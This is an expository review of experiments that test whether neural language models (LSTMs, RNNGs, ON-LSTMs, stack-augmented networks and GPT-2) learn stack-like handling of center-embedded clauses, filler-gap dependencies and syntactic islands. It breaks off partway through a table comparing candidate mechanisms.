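The researchers wrote 40 items, each a set of sentences sharing the same nouns and verbs. Every item comes in six versions:

| | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Short embedding | The diamond that the thief stole glittered. | The diamond that the thief glittered stole. |
| Long embedding | The diamond that the thief in the black mask stole glittered. | The diamond that the thief in the black mask glittered stole. |
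| Plain sentences | The thief stole. / The diamond glittered. | The thief glittered. / The diamond stole. |

The embedded versions all have depth one. In the long version, "in the black mask" adds four words between "the thief" and the verbs but no new clause, so a model has to hold the same two nouns for longer.

The outer subject is usually a thing, like the diamond, and its verb takes no object. The inner subject is usually a person, like the thief, and its verb does take one. Swapping the verbs therefore causes two problems, because thieves don't glitter and "glitter" can't take the diamond as its object. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), a benchmark with center-embedding tests of the same design, describes these two cues as verb transitivity and subject-verb plausibility. Not every item in that benchmark fits the usual pattern. In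 "The girl that the bug frightened shouted", from the list on Hugging Face, the outer subject is a person.

The plain sentences are a check on the materials. If a model gives "The thief glittered" and "The diamond stole" at least as high a probability as the sensible versions, it hasn't learned which verbs suit which nouns, and its results on the embedded sentences would mean little.

### The ordering effect

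At each of the two verb positions, Wilcox and colleagues subtracted the surprisal of the verb in the match version from that of the verb in the mismatch version. They added the two differences to get the ordering effect. For the short embedded sentence, the formula is:

ordering effect = [S(glittered | The diamond that the thief) − S(stole | The diamond that the thief)] + [S(stole | The diamond that the thief glittered) − S(glittered | The diamond that the thief stole)]

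S stands for surprisal in bits, and the words after the bar are those the model has already read. Here is the calculation with invented numbers:

| Position | Match | Mismatch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verb | "stole", 11 bits | "glittered", 12 bits | 1 bit |
| Second verb | "glittered", 9 bits | "stole", 14 bits | 5 bits |
| Total | 20 bits | 26 bits | 6 bits |

The ordering effect is 6 bits, so after "The diamond that the thief", this imaginary model gives "stole glittered" 64 (2⁶) times the probability of "glittered stole". An effect of zero would mean the model preferred neither order.

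Adding the surprisals at the two positions also controls for word frequency. "Glittered" is rarer than "stole", so its surprisal tends to be higher in any sentence. Both orders contain both verbs, so the rarity of "glittered" adds the same amount to each total and cancels out in the subtraction. It doesn't cancel at a single position, where the comparison is between two different words.

Wilcox and colleagues registered their studies publicly in advance. They predicted that if a model had learned the rules of center embedding and used them to predict words, its ordering effect would be at least as large in the embedded sentences as in the plain ones. They analyzed the results with a regression that separates the effect of sentence structure from differences between individual items.

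### The four models

| Model | Type | Size | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google LSTM | recurrent network | two layers of 8,192 units | about 800 million words of news |
| Gulordava LSTM | recurrent network | two layers of 650 units | 90 million words of Wikipedia |
| Transformer-XL | transformer | 0.8 billion parameters | the same news text as the Google LSTM |
| 5-gram | table of word sequences | uses the last four words | British National Corpus, 100 million words |

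Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) introduced the Google LSTM in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*. It reads each word as a string of characters, and each layer compresses its output to 1,024 numbers before passing it on. Of its 1.04 billion parameters, 820 million are in the final layer, which scores the possible next words. Training took three weeks on 32 graphics processors. On unseen news text, the model reached a perplexity of 30, meaning that on average it was as uncertain about the next word as if choosing among 30 equally likely words. Wilcox and colleagues describe it as the best LSTM then available without built-in grammatical structure.

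Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, built the smaller LSTM to study grammar. Its vocabulary is the 50,000 most frequent words, plus a marker for all other words. A stack with two slots is enough to hold the diamond and the thief. By Hewitt and colleagues' formula, such a stack needs 94 units for 50,000 types of item, about a seventh of one of this network's layers.

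Gulordava and colleagues had already found that similar networks could keep track of a subject across an embedded clause. They checked whether a network gave a higher probability to the verb form that agreed with a distant subject, as in "the girl the boys like is". In English sentences of this type, their five best networks chose correctly 89.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 68.7% when the researchers replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words with random ones of the same grammatical type. The networks had evidently learned something about structure, but they also relied on familiar combinations of words. This is a reason for caution about the diamond test, where the meaning of the words indicates the right order.

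The Google LSTM is about ten times larger than the Gulordava LSTM and was trained on about ten times as much data. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, assume that a child hears about 11 million words a year. By that estimate, the Gulordava LSTM was trained on about as many words as an eight-year-old has heard, and the Google LSTM on about as many as an 80-year-old has heard.

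Like other transformers, Transformer-XL draws directly on its representations of earlier words, whereas a standard recurrent network compresses them all into one hidden state. Ordinary transformers can only draw on words within a passage of fixed length. In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues added a mechanism that carries information from one passage to the next. The model was clearly better than the Google LSTM at predicting news text, with a reported perplexity of 21.8 on the benchmark where the LSTM scored 30.

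The baseline is the 5-gram model, which estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the previous four words in the training text. When that sequence is rare, the model falls back on shorter ones. To predict the second verb in the diamond sentence, it can use only "that the thief stole", which doesn't include "diamond".

### What the models did

All four models had a positive ordering effect on the plain sentences, so the noun-verb pairs worked as intended. On the embedded sentences, the 5-gram model's effect was not significantly different from zero in either the short or the long version. The three neural models had positive effects in both.

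For the Gulordava LSTM and Transformer-XL, the effect was somewhat smaller in the long embedded sentences than in the short ones or the plain ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. For the Google LSTM, the effect was larger in the embedded sentences than in the plain ones. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that this is because the embedded sentences provide more information before the verb. In "The thief stole", the model has seen only the thief before it reaches the verb, whereas in the embedded sentence it has also seen what he stole. They leave open why Transformer-XL, trained on the same text as the Google LSTM, didn't benefit similarly.

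Most of the effect came from the second verb. After "The diamond that the thief", the models assigned "stole" and "glittered" about equal probability. But they assigned "glittered" a much higher probability after "The diamond that the thief stole" than they assigned "stole" after "The diamond that the thief glittered".

The result at the second verb is the main evidence for something like a stack. Wilcox and colleagues argue that verb order would make no difference to a model that had learned only that each subject needs a plausible verb somewhere later. All three neural models instead linked the outer verb with the first subject, which the researchers describe as a first-in-last-out pattern. Their experiment wasn't designed to determine whether a network could produce the same pattern without a stack.

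The models did less well at the first verb, where they had no clear preference for "stole" over "glittered". If they were using a stack, the thief would be on top of it at that point, and "glittered" should be improbable until the thief has a verb. "Stole" is also the better grammatical fit, because the relative clause needs a verb that can take the diamond as its object.

Word frequency makes this look worse. Suppose "glittered" is one-eighth as common as "stole" (a difference of 3 bits). If the two are equally likely after "The diamond that the thief", the context must have raised the probability of "glittered" eight times as much as that of "stole". The obvious source of this boost is "diamond", which should not influence the choice of verb at that point. If the outer verbs in the other items are also rarer than the inner ones, the models recovered the expectation of the outer verb at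 the right moment but had not properly suppressed it beforehand.

### Fillers, gaps and islands

Wilcox and colleagues' second experiment tests suppression and recovery with a different kind of link between distant words. In "The diamond that the thief stole glittered", the object of "stole" is "the diamond", which comes before the verb instead of after it. Linguists call the empty place after "stole" a gap and the earlier phrase that belongs there a filler. In the question "Who did the count insult yesterday?", "who" is the filler and the gap comes after "insult".

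A filler needs a gap, and a gap needs a filler. Four versions of one sentence show this, with underscores marking the gaps (the models never see the underscores):

| | No gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | I know that the count insulted the hostess yesterday. | ✗ I know that the count insulted __ yesterday. |
| Filler | ✗ I know who the count insulted the hostess yesterday. | I know who the count insulted __ yesterday. |

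The two sentences marked with a cross are ungrammatical. Comparing versions gives two measures:

missing-object effect = S(yesterday | I know that the count insulted) − S(yesterday | I know who the count insulted)

filled-object effect = S(the hostess | I know who the count insulted) − S(the hostess | I know that the count insulted)

A large missing-object effect means that an earlier filler makes a gap less surprising to the model. A large filled-object effect means that an earlier filler makes an object more surprising where there could have been a gap. Earlier studies added the two effects together and measured both at the word after the gap. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) reports a typical total of about 4 bits in simple clauses. Wilcox and colleagues measured the two effects separately because a large total could come almost entirely from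 one of them, and because the surprise at a filled object should be greatest on the object itself.

Some parts of a sentence, which linguists call syntactic islands, can't contain a gap for a filler outside them. "Who did the hostess insult yesterday?" is fine, but "Who did the hostess insult the count that knows yesterday?" is not, because the gap after "knows" is inside a relative clause. John Robert Ross described these restrictions in 1967.

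The restriction applies only inside the island. In "I know who the count that insulted the hostess talked with yesterday", the relative clause "that insulted the hostess" is an island, and the gap comes later, after "with". A reader has to remember "who" throughout the relative clause without trying to place it there, then use it at the gap. A stack would store "who" first and "the count" on top of it, then remove "the count" at "talked" and "who" at the gap.

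Earlier work had dealt with the first half of this. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) reports that the Google and Gulordava LSTMs had learned the link between fillers and gaps, and that the link weakened inside most kinds of islands. But neither network had learned, for example, that a gap can't appear inside a subject, as in "I know who the painting by fetched a high price". Also in 2018, Shammur Chowdhury and Roberto Zamparelli doubted that their own networks had learned certain islands.

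A weaker link inside an island is also ambiguous, because the model might have learned that gaps can't occur there or might have lost track of the filler in a complicated sentence. If the link returns after the island, the model can't simply have lost the filler.

### Recovery after an island

Wilcox and colleagues tested two types of island, relative clauses attached to a noun and adjuncts (optional phrases or clauses such as "after insulting the hostess"). They compared five kinds of sentence, shown here with slightly altered wording:

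| Position of the gap | Example |
|---|---|
| No island | I know who the count from the north talked very loudly with __ on the terrace. |
| Inside an adjunct | ✗ I know who, after the count insulted __ on the terrace, the hostess talked with the countess. |
| After an adjunct | I know who, after insulting the hostess, the count talked with __ on the terrace. |
| Inside a relative clause | ✗ I know who the count that insulted __ on the terrace talked with the hostess. |
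| After a relative clause | I know who the count that insulted the hostess talked with __ on the terrace. |

For each kind, they wrote a template with three to seven options for every part of the sentence, generated thousands of sentences from it, and sampled 100 at random. A model that handles islands as people do should show large effects in the three grammatical sentences and small ones in the two ungrammatical ones.

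The missing-object effect was strong in all three neural models when there was no island, and it fell sharply inside both types of island. After a relative clause, it rose again in all three models. After an adjunct, it recovered significantly only in the Google LSTM.

In the Google LSTM, leaving out the filler raised the surprisal at the gap by only about 1 bit inside an island, which halves the probability. After an island, leaving it out raised the surprisal by 2 to 5 bits, which divides the probability by 4 to 32. For comparison, Wilcox and colleagues reported in 2021 that the same network had an effect of about 4 bits for a gap in the subject position of a simple clause. But in the island experiment, every model recovered only partially, with a significantly smaller effect after an island than in sentences without one.

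Only the Google LSTM regained a significant filled-object effect, and only after relative clauses. This is limited evidence of failure, because an object where a gap could have been does not make a sentence ungrammatical. The gap may still come later, as in "I know who the count insulted the hostess with". A model can represent that a filler needs a gap without assigning a high probability to a gap in any one place. But the effect was present in the sentences without islands, so something had weakened it.

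### Using up a filler

A filler normally fills only one gap. In "I know who talked very loudly with on the balcony", "who" is already the subject of "talked", so nothing is left to fill the gap after "with". If fillers were kept on a stack, "who" would already have been popped. But a gap inside an island shouldn't use up a filler outside it, because the two can't be linked.

Wilcox and colleagues tested this with sentences that had an earlier gap in the subject position, an adjunct, or a relative clause. A relative clause example is "I know who the old man that insulted __ talked loudly with __ on the balcony." They measured how much the filler still reduced the surprisal of the second gap.

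For both LSTMs, the filler helped significantly more when the first gap was in an island than when it was the subject. For Transformer-XL, this held for relative clauses but not for adjuncts. Results for the filled-object effect were again weaker, with no significant differences for either LSTM. The LSTMs' predictions about gaps therefore depended on where an earlier gap was, which a simple tally of fillers and gaps wouldn't explain.

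### Checks from later work

In 2021, Wilcox and colleagues used pronouns to test whether complicated clauses disrupt everything a network is keeping track of, including the filler. After "The actress", a model should give "her" a higher probability than "his" later in the sentence. They compared "The actress thinks they insulted her performance" with "The actress got mad after they insulted her performance", where the pronoun is inside an adjunct, a type of island. The preference for "her" was as strong inside the island as outside it, for the same two LSTMs and for the larger transformers GPT-2 and GPT-3, although the link between fillers and gaps weakened there. The results were similar for the other islands they could test this way, which supports the idea that the networks had learned something specific about gaps.

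That study tested four neural models on seven types of island. It found a significant island effect in 24 of the 28 tests, and the Google LSTM passed all seven of its tests. More recent assessments are mixed. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes the targeted studies of pretrained models as largely positive, but notes that such models miss known exceptions. One is the parasitic gap, a gap inside an island that becomes acceptable because there is another gap outside, as in "the report that I filed without reading". The paper also cites experiments in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn adjunct islands under stricter tests. The Gulordava LSTM's training text falls within that range.

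People don't treat islands as all-or-nothing either. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) points out that whether a phrase joined by "and" blocks a gap depends on what the phrase contains. So a model isn't always wrong when its expectations drop only partly, and a stack that simply switches expectations off and on would be too rigid to match human judgments.

### An approximate stack

Wilcox and colleagues conclude that the LSTMs learned an "approximate stack-like data structure" from ordinary text. They add that the networks' use of this structure depends on the particular words in the sentence, and that the networks often recover earlier expectations imperfectly, "especially for structures requiring deep stacks".

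The remark about deep stacks goes beyond the center-embedding experiment. All 40 items have depth one, so no sentence has more than two subjects waiting for verbs at once, and the phrase "in the black mask" adds length but not depth. The island sentences require a model to hold a filler as well as a subject, but the experiment doesn't vary how many clauses are nested. Better evidence comes from Futrell and colleagues' completion test, in which the same two LSTMs usually succeeded at depth one but could not reliably finish sentences of depth two.

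Wilcox and colleagues observe that the LSTMs tended to do better than Transformer-XL, even though Transformer-XL was better at predicting text. They suggest that having fewer parameters may have led the LSTMs to learn more robust generalizations. This could apply to the Gulordava LSTM, but the Google LSTM, which had the best results on islands, has more parameters than Transformer-XL (1.04 billion against 0.8 billion). Most of the Google LSTM's parameters, however, are in the layer that scores words. On the center-embedding items, all three neural models showed the expected effect.

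None of the three models was designed to represent phrases or clauses. Wilcox and colleagues expected networks with a stronger bias towards grammatical structure, such as recurrent neural network grammars, to do better on the same tests, but left that comparison for future work.

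## Do networks with built-in structure do better on the same sentences?

Comparing ordinary LSTMs with networks that have a stack or some other structure built in also helps test whether center-embedded sentences require stack-like memory. If putting the verbs in the right order takes such memory, a network with a built-in stack should score higher than one that has to develop its own. If it scores no higher, either the ordinary network has learned something just as good or the sentences don't require a stack.

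This comparison is hard to make fair. A stack only stores things, so the network still has to learn when to push and pop, and which verbs suit which nouns. A network with a perfect stack that has not seen "glittered" in training has no basis for ranking "The diamond that the thief stole glittered" above the version with the verbs swapped. Some designs also learn from parse trees, which mark the phrases in each sentence, so they get information that an ordinary language model doesn't.

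### A network that builds the tree as it goes

An ordinary language model only predicts the next word. *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) introduced the recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which generates a sentence together with its phrase structure. At each step, the RNNG opens a phrase of some type, adds a word, or closes the most recently opened phrase that is still open.

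Noji and Oseki (2021), in *Effective Batching for Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, explain how these actions change the stack. Opening a phrase pushes a marker for its type, and adding a word pushes a vector for the word. Closing a phrase pops everything back to its marker. A small second network then reads the popped items in both directions and compresses them into one vector, which goes back on the stack.

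Here is the diamond sentence, with a slightly simplified tree. An opening bracket marks a phrase that is still open, and square brackets mark a closed phrase that counts as one item.

| Actions | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|
| Open a sentence (S) and two noun phrases (NP) | (S, (NP, (NP |
| Add "The" and "diamond", then close | (S, (NP, [The diamond] |
| Open a relative clause (RC), add "that" | (S, (NP, [The diamond], (RC, that |
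| Open a noun phrase, add "the" and "thief", close | (S, (NP, [The diamond], (RC, that, [the thief] |
| Open a verb phrase, add "stole", close | (S, (NP, [The diamond], (RC, that, [the thief], [stole] |
| Close the relative clause | (S, (NP, [The diamond], [that the thief stole] |
| Close the noun phrase | (S, [The diamond that the thief stole] |
| Open a verb phrase, add "glittered", close | (S, [The diamond that the thief stole], [glittered] |
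| Close the sentence | [The diamond that the thief stole glittered] |

An RNNG also keeps a second stack, which holds an LSTM's hidden state for each item on the first. When a phrase closes, the RNNG removes the hidden states for its parts too, and the LSTM computes its next state from the one it had before the phrase opened. So when the noun phrase closes, the stack holds an open sentence and one noun phrase, as it would in "The diamond glittered". An ordinary LSTM would have to learn to set its gates so that the relative clause didn't disturb the earlier material.

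A network with a stack can still make errors on these sentences. The single vector for "The diamond that the thief stole" has to preserve the fact that the phrase is about a diamond and not a thief. The hidden state at the top of the stack also summarizes everything beneath it, so "diamond" can still raise the probability of "glittered" when the network should be predicting the verb for "thief", as it seems to have done in the ordinary networks.

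During training, the RNNG gets the correct tree for each sentence. During a test it gets only the words, and several trees may fit them. In the table, the network opens two noun phrases before "The", when it can't yet know that a relative clause is coming. Researchers therefore keep a list of the most probable partial trees, often 100 of them, and add up their probabilities:

surprisal(word *i*) = −log₂ [ P(words 1 to *i*) / P(words 1 to *i* − 1) ]

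Each P is the total probability of the trees on the list. Less probable trees drop off the list, so each P is a little too low.

### Memory cells in a fixed order

Yikang Shen and colleagues introduced the ordered-neurons LSTM (ON-LSTM) in 2019. Like any other LSTM, it takes plain text without parse trees, but its memory cells have a fixed order, and a cell can't be erased unless all the cells before it are erased too.

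An extra forget gate enforces this. The network assigns the cells shares that sum to 1, then adds the shares up from left to right. With six cells and shares of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, the running totals are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The network multiplies the old cell values by these totals, which erases the first two cells and keeps the other four. A matching input gate runs the other way, so new material enters the early cells first and reaches the later ones only if the network opens the gate that far.

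The early cells are therefore suited to information the network will soon discard, and the late cells to information it must keep longer. A network could store the diamond in the late cells and the thief in the early ones, then erase the early cells after reading the thief's verb. In the hand-built LSTM of Hewitt and colleagues, popping an item also shut the forget gates for its slot and every slot above it. The ON-LSTM has this pattern built in, but it gets no signal when a clause ends.

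### A stack with soft pushes and pops

Other researchers attach a separate stack to an ordinary recurrent network, called the controller. At each word, the controller selects an action on the stack and receives the top item as extra input. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, so the effect of the selection has to change smoothly with the weights, but a plain choice between pushing and popping switches abruptly. The usual solution is to carry out every action at once, each to a degree set by the controller.

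*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) describes a version that Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov proposed in 2015. For each word, the controller assigns probabilities to pushing, popping and doing nothing. The new stack is the average of the three possible stacks, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the stack has the thief on top and the diamond below, and on reading "stole" the controller assigns 0.8 to popping and 0.2 to doing nothing. The thief is then mostly popped, since the top item becomes 0.8 × diamond + 0.2 × thief and the item below becomes 0.2 × diamond.

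In the standard design, the stack's contents reach the controller one word late. The controller pops the thief after reading "stole", but it doesn't receive the uncovered diamond as input until it reads the next word, which is the verb it was supposed to predict. DuSell and Cotterell suspect that networks can learn to work around this lag, but that doing so makes simple tasks needlessly complicated. They added a direct connection from the stack to the network's predictions, which helped in some experiments but not others.

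Ambiguity is another difficulty. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", "kicked" looks like the main verb until "found" appears, and the two readings require different stack contents. According to DuSell (2020), in *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, earlier differentiable stacks could store only one version of their contents at a time. A nondeterministic stack instead follows every possible sequence of pushes and pops and weights each by its probability. An RNNG similarly keeps a list of partial trees during testing, but unlike the nondeterministic stack, it needs trees to learn from.

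### Trees against a thousand times more text

The first comparisons of RNNGs with LSTMs tested them on ordinary text and subject-verb agreement. Dyer and colleagues found that RNNGs predicted English and Chinese text better than the best sequential recurrent networks of the time. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) reports that Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues (2018) found RNNGs in certain configurations were also better at matching a verb to a distant subject.

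Futrell and colleagues trained an RNNG and a small LSTM on the same million words of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with parse trees. Both networks had 256-unit layers, but only the RNNG was trained on the trees. The researchers compared them with the Google and Gulordava LSTMs, which had been trained on about 800 and 90 times as much text, respectively.

Their sentences weren't center-embedded, but some of them required a network to keep track of an unfinished sentence across a whole clause. "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office" opens with "As", so a main clause has to follow. All four networks gave a second clause a higher probability after "As" than without it. But only the RNNG and the Gulordava LSTM gave a significantly lower probability to the sentence ending at "textbook" when it began with "As". When extra phrases and relative clauses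 lengthened the first clause, the effect of "As" stayed strongest in the RNNG, except with one type of relative clause. On this test, the RNNG's tree structure compensated for having much less training text.

Built-in structure was not enough when the test depended on particular verbs. In "When the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle", the vet can't be the object of "struggled", which never takes one. In "When the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle", a reader may at first assume that the dog scratched the vet. The two large LSTMs assigned significantly lower surprisal to "took off" after "struggled" than after "scratched". The difference was not significant for the RNNG, which has built-in structure, or for the small LSTM.

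The center-embedding items also require knowing which verbs take an object. A network trained on a million words could keep track of the clauses perfectly and still choose the wrong verb.

### Thirty-four test suites

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, by Jennifer Hu and colleagues, is a much larger comparison. It uses 34 test suites, 33 of them from earlier studies, usually with 20 to 30 items each. A model's score on a suite is the percentage of items on which its probabilities fit the suite's prediction. The suites fall into six groups by the kind of processing they require, such as agreement, long-distance dependencies and center embedding. They later became part of SyntaxGym, an online platform for running such tests, whose command-line tool is now deprecated.

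The researchers trained four kinds of neural network, and a 5-gram model as a baseline, on newspaper text. They used about 1, 5, 14 and 42 million words, with each collection containing the smaller ones, which made 20 combinations of model and data. The RNNG needs trees, so they ran an automatic parser over the text. This table describes the models trained on 42 million words:

| Model | Built-in structure | Layers and units | Parameters | Perplexity |
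|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 2 layers of 256 | 88.1 million | 57.1 |
| ON-LSTM | ordered memory cells | 3 layers of 1,150 | 89.2 million | 56.4 |
| RNNG | explicit stack and parse trees | 2 layers of 256 | 134.9 million | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 | none (a transformer) | 12 layers of 768 | 124.4 million | 32.1 |
| 5-gram | none | – | – | 106.1 |

They also tested five models that others had already trained on more text, including the Google and Gulordava LSTMs and two sizes of GPT-2.

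Two of the suites test center embedding, using items from Wilcox and colleagues' experiment. For example, a model passes an item in one suite if it gives "painted deteriorated" a higher probability than "deteriorated painted" after "The painting that the artist".

This is the same as asking whether the ordering effect is above zero, so a model that prefers the right order by 0.1 bits passes, as does one that prefers it by 7 bits.

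The other suite puts more words between the inner noun and its verb, as in "The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated." Wilcox and colleagues had lengthened their sentences with verbless phrases like "in the black mask", but "who lived long ago" is a relative clause inside another relative clause, so this sentence has depth two. It is an easy case of depth two because the verb "lived" comes right after "who".

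The center-embedding suites compare only two versions of each sentence, whereas most of the others compare four and require several inequalities to hold at once. A model guessing at random would pass half the center-embedding items, compared with about a quarter of the items across all the suites, so a score of 60% is weaker on center embedding than on most of the others. With only 25 items, a guessing model would score between 30% and 70% about 95% of the time, so modest differences between models on the two center-embedding suites are weak evidence by themselves.

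### What the scores showed

Across all 34 suites, every neural model did significantly better than chance. The plain LSTMs scored lowest of these, and the pretrained GPT-2-XL, the best model, scored more than twice as high. The 5-gram models never scored much above chance.

The kind of model affected the score more than the amount of training text did, though both effects were statistically significant. Going from 1 to 42 million words brought only a small average improvement, most of it on the agreement suites, where models trained on the smallest collection did badly. The differences between kinds of model varied from one group of suites to another.

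RNNGs scored about as well overall as the Google LSTM, which had learned from about 19 times as much text as the largest RNNG. They also matched the Gulordava LSTM in every group, including center embedding, with less than half its training text. A stack evidently helps a small recurrent network trained on limited text, which fits the idea that center-embedded sentences are easier for networks that have one. But the two pretrained GPT-2 models, which are transformers and have no built-in stack, outscored every other model in every group, including center embedding.

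At 42 million words, the RNNG scored much better than the LSTM on grammar, although it predicted text less well, with a perplexity of 69.6 against 57.1. Part of the RNNG's higher perplexity may come from its search through partial trees, which leaves out some probability. Noji and Oseki found that the perplexity of one of their RNNGs fell from 52.3 to 47.5 when the search kept 1,000 partial trees instead of 100. That 4.8-point drop is a little over a third of the 12.5-point gap between the RNNG and the LSTM, though it was measured on a different model. Even if the two models had equal perplexity, perplexity wouldn't explain the difference in their grammar scores.

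Hu and colleagues also compared five suites, including center embedding, with versions that had irrelevant words added before the critical verb or phrase. RNNGs were much more robust to the added words than ON-LSTMs. GPT-2-XL was close to perfect on the original versions and no worse on the longer ones. The ON-LSTM's result is disappointing because its ordered cells are meant to protect older material from newer material.

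### Help from outside the training text

The models differ in more than architecture. GPT-2 reads text in fragments of words, and Hu and colleagues took their list of fragments from OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Their own GPT-2 models therefore contained some information from a much larger collection. When the researchers retrained these models on whole words, perplexity remained good but grammar scores fell sharply, so much of the small GPT-2 models' success may have come from the fragments.

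The RNNG trained on the same words as the LSTM, but it also received a parse tree for every training sentence, produced by a parser that had itself learned from trees. Its advantage could come from the stack, the trees or the combination, and comparing RNNGs with LSTMs can't show which. Among the recurrent networks, the ON-LSTM comes closest to a test of structure without trees. It didn't match the RNNG, but its structure is also much weaker than a real stack.

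Network size is a further complication. By Hewitt and colleagues' formula, a two-slot stack that can hold any of the 170,000 word types in the largest collection takes 106 units. Hu and colleagues' LSTM had 256 units in each layer, enough for such a stack but with far fewer left over than in the Google or Gulordava LSTM.

### More text for the RNNG

If an RNNG's advantage came only from making up for scarce data, it should shrink as the training text grows. This was difficult to check for years because RNNGs are slow to train. Graphics processors work fastest when they do the same operation on many sentences at once, but an RNNG opens and closes phrases at different points in different sentences. Noji and Oseki found a way to process many sentences together, which made training about six times as fast as with the existing software.

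They then trained RNNGs on 42 and 100 million words of Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser, and compared them with an LSTM of the same size (35 million parameters) trained on the 100 million words. The RNNG still improved with more text, and at 100 million words it generally scored higher than the LSTM. It beat GPT-2 on agreement and on licensing, the group of tests on words like "any" and "herself", but not on center embedding.

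The LSTM did better than the RNNG only on long-distance dependencies, because of sentences like "What he did was prepare the meal." A model should assign "prepare" lower surprisal here than in "What he ate was prepare the meal." The LSTM got nearly all of these right and the RNNG did badly. The trees give both sentences the same structure, so they don't distinguish "did" from "ate". Noji and Oseki conjecture that, as an RNNG comes to rely more on its trees, it may lose simple associations between words, such as the one between "did" and "prepare", that an LSTM picks up from the text. However, the LSTM's accuracy fell steeply when extra words came between "did" and "prepare".

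Both orders of "painted" and "deteriorated" can have the same tree, with one verb in the relative clause and the other in the main clause. They differ in whether each verb suits its noun, and an RNNG has to learn that from the words, as an LSTM does. This may limit how much an RNNG can gain on the center-embedding suites.

### The Spanish suites

*Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models* (Pérez-Mayos, Táboas García and colleagues, 2021) introduces a Spanish version of SyntaxGym with 26 suites, including both center-embedding suites. The basic suite includes "La tormenta que el capitán capeó amainó" ("The storm that the captain weathered abated"), to which a model should assign lower surprisal than to the version ending "amainó capeó". As in English, captains weather storms, and storms abate. The other suite lengthens the sentence with a phrase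 after the inner noun, so the embedding stays at depth one.

Pérez-Mayos and colleagues tested three transformers on the Spanish suites: BETO, trained only on Spanish, and the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R. These models normally fill in a missing word using the words on both sides of it, so the researchers hid everything to the right of the word they were scoring. XLM-R did noticeably better on center embedding in Spanish than in English, and all three models did worse on average when the sentences contained extra material. The study didn't include any recurrent networks, so it doesn't show whether the RNNG's advantage carries over to Spanish, though the suites could be used to test this.

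### Differentiable stacks and real text

RNNGs combine a stack with training on trees. A recurrent network with a differentiable stack can learn from plain text, so testing one would help separate the effect of the stack from that of the trees. Such networks do well on artificial languages. DuSell and Chiang (2021) trained an improved nondeterministic stack network on five context-free languages in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Differentiable Nondeterministic Stacks*. It came within 0.05 nats (about 0.07 bits) of the best possible prediction on each language, closer than any earlier stack network.

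The gains have been smaller on natural language. *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks* (2019) reports that adding a stack to an LSTM didn't improve its predictions of text. However, the pushes and pops matched the standard analysis of sentences reasonably well, and the stack helped the network choose singular or plural verbs in complicated sentences. DuSell's dissertation, *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023), reports that nondeterministic stacks gave recurrent networks a lower perplexity on natural language than earlier stacks did. A stack also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a general rule for nesting, since the stack networks that Lakretz and colleagues trained failed at new depths, as did the other networks they trained.

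DuSell and Cotterell's 2025 experiments are the most recent, but their training sentences come from small artificial grammars. One of their tasks is turning a statement into a question. In training, the first auxiliary verb is always the main one, as in "My walrus does move", so a network could learn to move either the main auxiliary or the first one. The test sentences have a relative clause in the subject, as in "The salamanders who do sleep don't amuse my newt." The correct question starts with "Don't", but a network that moves the first auxiliary starts with "Do".

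A plain transformer produced the complete correct question with a probability of 0.5% on average. A transformer with a nondeterministic stack in one of its layers reached 32%, though results varied widely across the five training runs. The recurrent networks did poorly even on sentences like those in training, where the plain LSTM produced correct outputs 0.3% of the time and the best LSTM with a stack reached 12%.

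This failure is probably weak evidence about nesting, because a network forming a question has to repeat most of the sentence in its original order, and a stack returns items in reverse. The transformers could look back and copy, whereas a recurrent network had to fit the whole sentence into its hidden state. In a second comparison, McCoy and colleagues (2020) let their recurrent networks, including the ON-LSTM, look back at the input. The ON-LSTM got 93% of outputs correct on the training pattern but began only 5% of the new questions with the right word, compared with 99% for a network whose computations followed the correct parse tree.

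## Could a network pass the test without a stack?

The two pretrained GPT-2 models have no built-in stack, yet they outscored the RNNGs on the center-embedding suites, so a network can evidently pass without being given one. It may have formed a stack in training, which is how Wilcox and colleagues explain their networks' preference for "stole glittered" over "glittered stole". Or it may have formed a simpler mechanism that happens to favor the same order. One way to tell is to work out what each simpler mechanism would do at each verb and compare that with what the networks did. The comparison below analyzes the published design and results. It is not a new experiment, and its surprisals are invented.

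Any explanation has to account for where the ordering effect arose. After "The diamond that the thief", the networks gave "stole" and "glittered" about equal probability. Most of the effect came from the second verb, where they strongly favored the right order.

### Five mechanisms

The table gives a verb's surprisal in the wrong order minus its surprisal in the right order, so a positive number means the network gave the verb a higher probability in the right order. For example, if a verb has a surprisal of 4 bits when the network pairs it with the noun it suits and 10 bits when the network pairs it with the other noun, the difference is 6 bits.

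| Mechanism | What the network remembers | First verb | Second verb | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest noun | only the latest noun | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Unordered set | both nouns but not their order; each verb crosses off the noun it suits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First-noun slot plus recency | the first noun, plus a fading influence from recent words | 0 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| Two slots | the first noun and the second noun, each in a fixed place | +6 | +6 | +12 |
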